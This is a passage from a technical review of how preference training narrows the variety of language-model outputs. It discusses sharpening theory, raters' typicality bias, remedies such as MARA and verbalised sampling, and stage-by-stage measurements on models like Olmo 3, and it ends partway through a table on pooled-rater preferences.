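On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the method outperformed ordinary DPO by 10 per cent, while DPO did best on easy and medium problems. This fits the theory, because variety helps only when the most likely approach fails. Too much variety lowered quality, however, and the best results came at settings between the usual one and α = 1, where the policy would match the split in raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement in the labels is random error, which sharpening usefully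 removes.

### Rewarding the rare good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good answer z as an anchor and gives every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The last term cancels π₀(y) in the formula for the ideal policy, so every good answer gets the same probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned in many runs to give both about equally often.

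They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts against a Skywork reward model, then tested the trained model on creative questions. In the table, the quality score comes from a second reward model, and RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO. One version of MARA uses the ordinary KL divergence, and the other uses the forward KL divergence.

| Training | Quality score | Variety of phrasing | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
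|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of phrasing, but did not restore the variety of meaning that training had removed. Its best count of distinct answers exceeds GRPO's by 0.66, but each count has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Ordinary training did not cause a collapse in variety here. It made phrasing more varied and meaning somewhat less varied, and left the number of distinct answers about the same. The theory describes the end point of training, and a short run may stop long before reaching it.

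Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the fraction of its group that gives the same answer. If one answer makes up half of a group of 16, another appears once, and both are correct, the first earns 2 and the second would earn 16, though a cap limits such large rewards. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions each model found.

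| Puzzle | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

The gains are large, but their size depends on tuning. On the causal puzzles, other group sizes and caps gave results as low as 18 per cent. Rewarding rare solutions more increases variety, but this doesn't prove that maximising expected reward caused the narrowing, because a bonus for rarity should help whatever the cause. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for graphs but much harder for career advice.

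*MaD-RL* (2026) similarly requires someone to decide in advance which categories matter. Alongside the ordinary task reward, it rewards a policy for matching a developer-specified distribution over those categories, such as equal shares for each.

### Giving the same model several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that trains one model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, so that no single distribution has to be both varied and good. The only instruction for each role is its number, as in "You are role 1". An answer earns a variety bonus for being far in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if its quality score passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt.

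The two-answer formula doesn't cover this, because it applies to one prompt at a time. Each role makes a slightly different prompt, so the policy can put most of its probability on one answer in each role and still give six different answers across the roles. Without a role, the model goes back to giving ordinary single answers, so a user who asks the same question again may see little benefit.

When asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. On open-ended prompts that were not in the training data, the average distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 63 to 73 per cent. But variety barely changed when the task was to propose future research papers. When the model was allowed to reason before answering, variety on a creative benchmark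 tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The team's ablation, which removed parts of the reward, is better evidence about the cause. Training on quality alone produced less varied answers than giving the untrained model the six roles, as the theory predicts. Training on variety alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

A model can also satisfy the variety bonus in odd ways. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six answers. The trained model named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

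### Uniform answers need not be bland

Sharpening explains why a model repeats an answer, but not which one. If raters slightly prefer a distinctive answer to a generic one, the model will repeat the distinctive one.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it produces the same opening or numbered list across many prompts only if the reward or the reference model favours that feature on each of them. Similarly, a generic answer becomes more likely than specific alternatives either because it scores higher, or because it scores about the same and already has a higher probability under the reference model.

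## Raters' preference for familiar text

A stock joke about coffee may score higher than an unusual one because raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people have this preference, which they call typicality bias, even when the quality is equal, and that a reward model trained on people's choices learns it. If they are right, a more accurate reward model would not make answers less generic.

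### A reward for likely text

Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model, which has had only pretraining, gives to an answer. Pretraining fits a model to an enormous body of text, so the wording it finds likely is roughly the wording people often use. The reward then has two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here q is true quality and α is the strength of the bias. The formula for the ideal policy contains exp(r/β), which turns the second part into π₀ raised to the power α/β. This multiplies the π₀ already in the formula, so the policy becomes proportional to

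π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely, much as lowering the sampling temperature does. The two powers combine into one exponent only if the same model measures familiarity and serves as the reference model. In practice, the reference model has usually also had supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose two answers are equally good and have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the bias, the policy keeps those proportions at any β. With α/β at 2, the exponent on the reference probabilities is 3. Since 0.6³ is 0.216 and 0.4³ is 0.064, the policy gives the first answer 77 per cent of the time and the second 23 per cent. Cutting β to a fifth raises α/β to 10 and the first answer's share to 99 per cent. Requests for jokes and stories have many answers of about equal quality, so a slight preference for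 familiar text can determine which one the policy repeats.

The bias also raises the bar for an answer that is better but rarer. For a rare answer B to become as common as A, its lead in quality must be

(α + β) · log(π₀(A) / π₀(B))

If A is ten times as likely as B under the reference model and β is 0.1, B needs a lead of 0.23 points without the raters' bias and 0.69 points with a bias of α = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the required lead falls towards zero without the bias, but only towards 0.46 points with it. Stronger optimisation can therefore overcome the higher probability that the reference model assigns to common answers, but it can't overcome the raters' bias towards them.

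### Findings from psychology

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on four ideas from psychology. People come to like things they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect), and things that come easily to mind seem more likely (the availability heuristic). Text that is easy to process seems truer and better written (processing fluency). People also accept information less critically when it fits what they expect (schema congruity theory).

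This research did not involve people comparing chatbot answers, and people don't always prefer the familiar. On schema congruity, the paper cites 1989 product evaluation experiments by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, in which people rated products moderately at odds with their expectations above products that matched them. A joke without surprise may fare badly for the same reason. The psychology makes the bias plausible, but establishing its size, and even its direction, requires preference data.

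### Estimating the bias

For their main estimate in *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They calculated how likely each answer was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used these likelihoods to fit the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which answer in each pair people had rated more helpful. They also fitted the formula to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

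| Pairs | Base model | α, with standard error | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 1.42 |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 1.47 |
| All, adjusted for correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 1.80 |
| All, adjusted for correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 1.83 |

The last column shows how much an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating rise when it is more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs. Odds of 1.42 to 1 correspond to a 59 per cent chance. The standard errors are so small that the association is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. It is about as strong as the preference for length that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Chatbot Arena votes.

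A second test used five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four collections of comparisons. The researchers checked whether each model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The models did so in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the collection. The margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figures are barely distinguishable from chance.

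This test is weaker evidence of a bias because it doesn't hold quality constant. The pattern also appears in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so human psychology can't be the direct cause in every case. However, GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from people's writing or from training on their preferences.

### Familiarity or quality?

The HelpSteer estimate controls for correctness but not for coherence, complexity or verbosity, which the raters also scored. A helpful answer has to be clear, complete and relevant as well as correct. A muddled sentence or a sudden change of subject makes an answer both less helpful and less likely under a base model. Some of the estimated preference for familiar text may therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing.

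Two answers matched on correctness can both be wrong, so α, the estimated preference for more likely text, averages over good and bad answers. It could be positive mainly because people dislike garbled answers. The preference would explain why a model repeats one joke only if raters preferred the more likely of two good jokes, and the estimate doesn't isolate such pairs.

Even if likelihood partly measures quality, the ideal policy narrows in the same way, because the formula depends only on how the reward rises with reference probability. But the remedy would change, because subtracting the familiarity term from the reward would also remove credit that clear writing deserves, just as some corrections for length removed credit for useful detail.

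Researchers could test this preference more cleanly by rewriting answers to be more or less familiar while keeping their content the same. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting test, people mildly disliked vagueness and other exaggerated features, which counts against a general taste for generic content. But a specific answer can still use familiar wording, and the probability a base model assigns to an answer reflects both its ideas and its wording.

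Some stock answers can arise without raters preferring familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Why the bias need not shorten answers

Raters often choose longer answers, which seems to conflict with typicality bias, because every extra token lowers a text's total log probability. If each token lowered it by 1 and α were 0.57, an answer 100 tokens longer would lose 57 points of reward, and under the Bradley–Terry formula raters would almost never choose it.

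The conflict comes from a mismatch in the paper. The theoretical formula uses the total log probability, whereas the estimates of α use the average per token, which doesn't automatically fall as a text gets longer. The estimates therefore can't go straight into the formula. If the reward depends on the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is

1 + α / (βL)

When α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the original formula gives an exponent of 6.7. The per-token version gives only 1.057 for a 100-token answer, so it barely sharpens the odds between individual texts of that length.

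The bias can still strongly affect which kind of answer the policy gives. Suppose two kinds of joke are equally good and equally common under the reference model, but the wording of one is more typical by one standard deviation. Raters then choose the more typical kind with odds of 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, the trained policy produces that kind with those odds raised to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1.

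A preference for a high average log probability per token could even encourage padding. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.5 per token. A restated question and a cheerful closing add 50 more predictable tokens, which average −0.5. The answer's average rises to −1.17, which adds 0.19 points of reward when α is 0.57, even though its total log probability falls from −150 to −175.

Raters may also prefer longer answers for reasons other than familiarity, so length and familiarity can both add to the reward. The HelpSteer fit did not adjust for length, which makes α harder to interpret. Words late in a text are often easier to predict because more context precedes them, so the words in longer answers tend to be more predictable on average. Part of the estimated preference for familiar text could therefore be a preference for longer answers.

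### How reward models score equally good answers

The typicality account concerns answers of equal quality, so it matters how reward models score such answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many human ratings per item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people judge which answer was better in each of ten pairs per prompt, and people often disagreed.

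The team compared average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score: the probability of each answer under 56 language models, the scores of six highly ranked reward models, and the ratings of four language models acting as judges. They repeated the comparison for answers that people had rated similarly and for answers on which people disagreed most. In both groups, all three scores correlated less well with the human averages than in the full set.

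Jiang and colleagues infer that training with reward models makes a policy overvalue one answer among several that people like equally. Strong optimisation would magnify even a small error of this kind, but answers would become generic only if the errors favoured familiar text on many prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' account of typicality bias requires that an answer's likelihood under a language model influence people's choices among answers of similar quality. Among such answers, likelihood predicted people's ratings less well than it did overall, which fits the suspicion that it mostly separates good answers from bad ones.

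However, part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect. When answers have nearly the same average rating, much of the remaining difference comes from which 25 people happened to rate them, so even a perfect measure of quality would correlate weakly with the ratings. An average is also less precise when ratings are widely split. A more informative test would compare the variation in reward models' scores among answers that people rate equally with the variation among all answers.

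### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalised sampling, a way to get varied answers without retraining the model. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model that always gives its most likely joke should give its most likely set of jokes when asked for a set, and that set will usually contain different jokes.

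They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. They collected 30 texts per prompt, five at a time when using verbalised sampling. They measured variety partly by the average distance in meaning between texts, as a percentage. In a smaller study, people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Distance: one at a time | Distance: list | Distance: list with probabilities | People: one at a time | People: list | People: list with probabilities |
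|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalised sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as asking for one text at a time. But asking for a list without probabilities gave 59 to 89 per cent of that gain. People saw a larger benefit from the probabilities for poems and stories, though with only 30 pairs per method and task, differences of about 0.3 could be due to chance.

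Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's stated probabilities could reproduce the base model's proportions, whereas choosing at random from a list gives every item the same weight. Their proof shows that such probabilities exist, but not that a model will state them. In one test, a model asked directly to name a US state answered California 95 per cent of the time. The probabilities it stated, averaged over ten trials, were close to the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus. The model may have recovered a distribution it learned in pretraining, or it may have drawn on general knowledge of which states people mention most.

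*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) later reported the same contrast with travel destinations. Asking for a single destination 300 separate times produced only two different answers, while asking once for a list with probabilities produced 35. Models that repeat themselves can evidently still produce many other answers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that verbalised sampling recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's variety.

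These results don't show that typicality bias hid the variety. Any process that concentrates probability on one answer to each prompt, including sharpening without rater bias, would still let the model give different answers when asked for several at once. When a model writes a list, the earlier items are also in its context, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests.

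In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models for all the answers they could think of, either with probabilities (verbalised sampling) or without (a plain list). They put the request either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. They measured coverage, which is the total quality of all distinct answers divided by the maximum possible. The table gives the results for 50 answers per question.

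| Model and place of the request | Open questions: list | Open questions: with probabilities | Fixed-answer questions: list | Fixed-answer questions: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 10.0% | 9.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 11.0% | 8.7% | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |

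Adding probabilities clearly helped in only one of the eight comparisons, and with GPT-4o it lowered coverage when the request was in the user's message. For each model, a plain list gave the best result on open questions. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time and measured variety separately from quality, so both sets of results can be right. Together they suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for several answers at once and the probabilities help only under some conditions.

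Asking for longer lists can also lower quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested 18 models on a larger set of real user prompts. With a model picked at random for each prompt, 50 answers requested one at a time included an average of 13.7 distinct ones and had a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for full lists doubled the distinct answers to 27.8 but lowered mean quality to 3.7, and answers later in the list were worse. Short lists don't always reduce quality. When Zhang and colleagues told models to think step by step before giving five poems with probabilities, variety rose from 11.4 to 25.8 per cent and an automated judge's quality score rose from 61.9 to 64.7.

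## Which training stage removes variety

If reward optimisation makes a model's answers more alike, they should be more varied just before that stage than just after it. Researchers can test this by comparing versions of one model saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. An early attempt to identify the responsible stage went wrong because outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had trained the model.

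### The text-davinci-002 correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, when asked "are bugs real?", replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often assigning a probability above 99 per cent to a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older pretrained model davinci chose fairly evenly. When janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs and let the model continue, the model usually returned to nearly the same closing sentence.

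The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus changed the title and added a correction. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on highly scored samples from its models. Only the next version, text-davinci-003, was trained with PPO against a reward model.

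The observations still hold, but they aren't evidence that optimising against a reward model narrows output, because text-davinci-002 wasn't trained that way. Human preferences could still be a cause. Training only on samples that raters scored highly passes on the raters' tastes, and imitating a narrow set of examples can concentrate probability without any reward.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) compared both models with the pretrained model behind them. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which had received RLHF. On four prompts for random numbers, the pretrained model was not consistently the most varied. One commenter objected that single-token probabilities can miss the repetition readers notice, because a model may be able to word each step in many ways and still always reach the same outcome. The commenter cited a case from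 janus's post in which a model that OpenAI researchers had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party.

### Supervised tuning and PPO in 2023

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided the uncertainty about training by producing their own models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, using Stiennon and colleagues' data, then optimised it with PPO at a β of 0.05. They also applied best-of-16 to the fine-tuned model. To measure variety within a prompt, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. For variety across prompts, they compared one summary from each post. They used three measures:

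- Variety of phrasing counts the different sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for the amount of text.
- Variety of meaning is the average distance between answers after another model has converted each into a point in space.
- Logical variety is higher when sentences from different answers contradict each other and lower when one follows from another.

Within a prompt, PPO greatly reduced variety of phrasing and meaning, but logical variety hardly changed. Across prompts, the reduction was much smaller. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, yet across prompts its summaries were at least as varied in phrasing and meaning as those of the fine-tuned model. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone couldn't explain the loss of variety across prompts. But best-of-16 optimises less strongly, since it can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as in the distribution it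 samples from. PPO has no such limit, so the difference may come from the strength of optimisation rather than the method.

Raising β, which should keep the policy closer to the fine-tuned model, lowered both the quality of answers and the variety among answers to the same prompt. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict this. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in variety between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, worked poorly on these longer answers. Their evidence that PPO reduces variety therefore comes from short summaries. Their comparison also starts from a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't measure how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

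### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, began with the pretrained model. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model after every stage of three training sequences:

- Think learns from 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.
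- Instruct starts from Think's fine-tuned version and learns from 2.2 million examples with a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning follow.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. It has six versions, trained on different kinds of task.

The team sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they varied in meaning. The table gives each stage's average change as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

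| Sequence | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, 16 answers from the pretrained model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, while 16 answers from the finished Think or Instruct model contained about 1.8.

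Variety fell most during supervised tuning in both full sequences, but the order of the stages affects these figures. DPO may have removed little variety from Think because little was left. Instruct also regained some variety during supervised tuning, which its figure for that stage doesn't show. Its starting point had already lost 62 per cent of its variety, and training on the broader data restored a median of 40 per cent of that loss. DPO then removed much of what had been restored.

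The stage responsible also depends on the task. The next table shows the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt.

| Task | Pretrained | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 |
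| PRISM questions | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 |

In the Instruct sequence, DPO removed two-thirds of the remaining variety from news summaries, which fits Kirk and colleagues' results for summarisation. Supervised tuning had already removed most of the variety from stories and answers to PRISM questions. In mathematics, DPO made Instruct's answers more varied, but reinforcement learning then cut their variety by almost half.

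Reinforcement learning can leave most variety intact, even without a KL penalty, as it did in the RL-Zero models. But these models improved less than Think, solving 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with Think's 93 per cent. Automated judges also preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. Training that never rewards stories is unlikely to change much about how a model writes them. None of the three sequences used PPO against a learned reward model, so DPO is the only test of preference optimisation.

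Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different trajectories to the training data, especially Think's reliance on two teachers. That is plausible, but the two supervised datasets also differ in format, and Instruct started from a model that had already been through Think's supervised stage. DeepSeek also trained R1, one of the teachers, with reinforcement learning, so a model that imitates R1's answers may inherit a loss of variety from R1's reward optimisation. In the comparison, that loss would appear to come from supervised tuning.

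The team also tested whether writing out reasoning narrowed Think's final answers, by making the model answer without it. The distance between Reddit summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, and between news summaries from 0.091 to 0.220, which contradicts the team's conclusion that variety did not recover on any task. The news summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may be error. Variety rose only slightly in stories and barely changed in mathematics.

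### Narrowing without reinforcement learning

A simpler test asks the model to reproduce a given distribution, such as answering A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran this test on five distributions, prompting 200 times for each. They measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target.

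For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family, the average distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning and DPO therefore increased the distance by about the same amount in this model. The distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, which had no RLHF according to public descriptions. For Llama-3.1-8B, which did have RLHF, it rose less, from 0.19 to 0.34.

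More training alone doesn't explain the change. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens scored 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540. However, even the pretrained models did badly on this test. Following an instruction to randomise is also a narrow skill, so a model could fail the test and still write varied stories.

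### When supervised tuning restores variety

Supervised tuning can also correct a lack of variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They compare models with people by dividing the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

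The tests used four small instruction-tuned models. On three large social surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where answers were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the survey ratios close to 1 and moved the programming ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

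A small training set can make a model's answers either more or less uniform than people's. Suppose people answer a question yes or no equally often, and half of the trained models answer yes 60 per cent of the time while the other half do so 40 per cent of the time. The models are right on average, but two answers from any one of them match 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. Now suppose 90 per cent of people say yes, but the model starts at 50 per cent and has learned little. Two human answers match 82 per cent of the time and two of the model's only 50 per cent, so the model's match rate is 0.61 times the human rate.

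Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the human distribution p and the model's distribution q differ by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q). If the divergence is 0.01, for example, they differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore reproduce the data's variety, whether the data varies a lot or a little. This fits the Olmo results, where the training data came from two teachers and had little variety.

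Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to post-training data. A model that learned such stories well would tend to repeat them without any reward for doing so. But a pattern's presence in the data doesn't fully explain why a model concentrates on so few answers. In tests on 20 models, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that banning overused names led models to overuse new ones. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of requests for a random integer from 1 to 100, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent.

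### Default answers and lost alternatives

A model that always gives one answer by default may still be able to give others when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured models' default answers separately from their ability to give others. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then asked new questions either neutrally or with an instruction to answer from a stated side.

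With supervised tuning, models chose the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions early in the first pass through the data. DPO and RLHF had a similar effect. As training continued, models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. With DPO and RLHF, this decline was greater when the penalty for departing from the starting model was weaker. The decline extended to topics outside the training data and eventually to answers in the model's own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions.

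The models could often no longer identify which choice expressed the requested side, and most of these failures were not refusals. Training them only to recognise the sides restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged, so the loss was at least partly reversible. Every training example favoured one side unless the team deliberately flipped some labels, so the experiment shows what one-sided data can do under all three methods, but not how one-sided ordinary training data is.

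### Similar answers from different companies

Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* also compared finished models from different companies. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the pairings of DeepSeek-V3 with models from OpenAI and Alibaba were among the most similar.

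When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group chose a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had its own distinct answers.

Answers to the same prompt share a subject, which raises their similarity even when the ideas differ. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs came from different prompts, so they aren't a fair baseline. The examples of shared metaphors and phrases are more convincing than the averages.

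Sharpening within each model doesn't explain this agreement, because each could sharpen towards a different response. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output as possible causes, but tested neither. Similarities between reward models could also contribute, since all five that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to text typical of the same Qwen model. Comparing the pretrained versions of these assistants would help separate the explanations, but companies rarely release them.

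### How measurement can change the verdict

Whether training appears to reduce variety can depend on the measure. Between the pretrained Olmo 3 and the finished Think model, variety of meaning in stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Logical variety hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.12. Part of the rise in phrasing variety may reflect less repetition, since a pretrained model that gets stuck repeating a sentence scores poorly on that measure.

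The measured loss of variety depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model chooses between two words 60 to 40 before training and 90 to 10 afterwards. At a temperature of 1, the chance that two attempts differ falls from 48 to 18 per cent, so 38 per cent of the variety remains. A temperature of 0.6 raises the odds to the power 1/0.6, so the chance falls from 45 to 5 per cent and only 11 per cent of the variety remains. Kirk and colleagues sampled at 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so the percentages in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model, including the pretrained Olmo 3, for which the recommended setting is 1.

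Raising the temperature won't necessarily restore the variety that training removed. In janus's tests, text-davinci-002 kept giving its stock reply at a temperature of 1.4 and produced gibberish at 1.9. Jang and colleagues found that on some targets the most likely option was over a million times as likely as the second (a gap of more than 14 in natural log probability). Bringing those odds to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the service they used allows at most 2.

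Text length can also distort comparisons of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that common measures of variety give short texts higher scores. Because preference training often lengthens answers, it may appear to reduce variety more than it does. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this and found that length did not explain how their models ranked on variety.

Pretrained models also produce more wrong answers, which adds to their variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained on instructions with checkable requirements and 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, the figures were 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent. Much of the apparent loss in code therefore came from models producing fewer programs that didn't work. The same filter is harder to apply to stories,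 which have no correct answer.

Some comparisons favour the tuned model. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, in which Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality answers. Suppose a pretrained model gives 16 different answers, of which four are good, and a tuned model gives 15 good answers of six kinds. The tuned model gives six distinct good answers instead of four, but two good answers picked at random from it are more likely to be alike. The number of distinct good answers matters most to one person who reads all 16 answers, while the chance of a match matters more when many people ask the same question and each reads only one.

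## Whether blandness comes from pooling many raters

Sharpening makes a model repeat an answer, but it doesn't explain why the repeated answer is so often bland. A popular explanation is that the reward model learns from too many people at once. Two commenters on janus's 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* gave early informal versions of it. xuan suspected that RLHF narrows a model because people have to judge answers on a single scale of goodness, although answers can be good in different ways. Gwern replied that the policy learns to please one imaginary rater, the reward model, which is a synthesis of the "lowest common denominator" of all the crowdworkers. OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model that janus tested, but the argument doesn't depend on that case.

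It has four steps:

1. Raters differ in what they like.
2. The developer fits one reward model to all their choices, without telling it who made each one.
3. That reward model scores an answer nobody dislikes above answers that some people love and others can't stand.
4. Optimisation turns the small lead into near-certainty.

*The rise of opinionated models* (2025) makes the same argument about pictures. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography, another loves minimalist drawings, and a model that learns from both pleases neither.

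Developers commonly fit one reward model to all raters, and the formula for the ideal policy shows how a small lead grows. It is less certain that the inoffensive answer scores best, because that depends on the numbers.

### Two groups and three answers

Suppose two equal groups of raters compare three answers to a user who asks how to regain enthusiasm for a career. Answer A tells the user to resign within a month. Answer B tells the user to stop looking for meaning at work. Answer C recommends setting goals and finding a mentor.

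| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (vivid) | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B (vivid) | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
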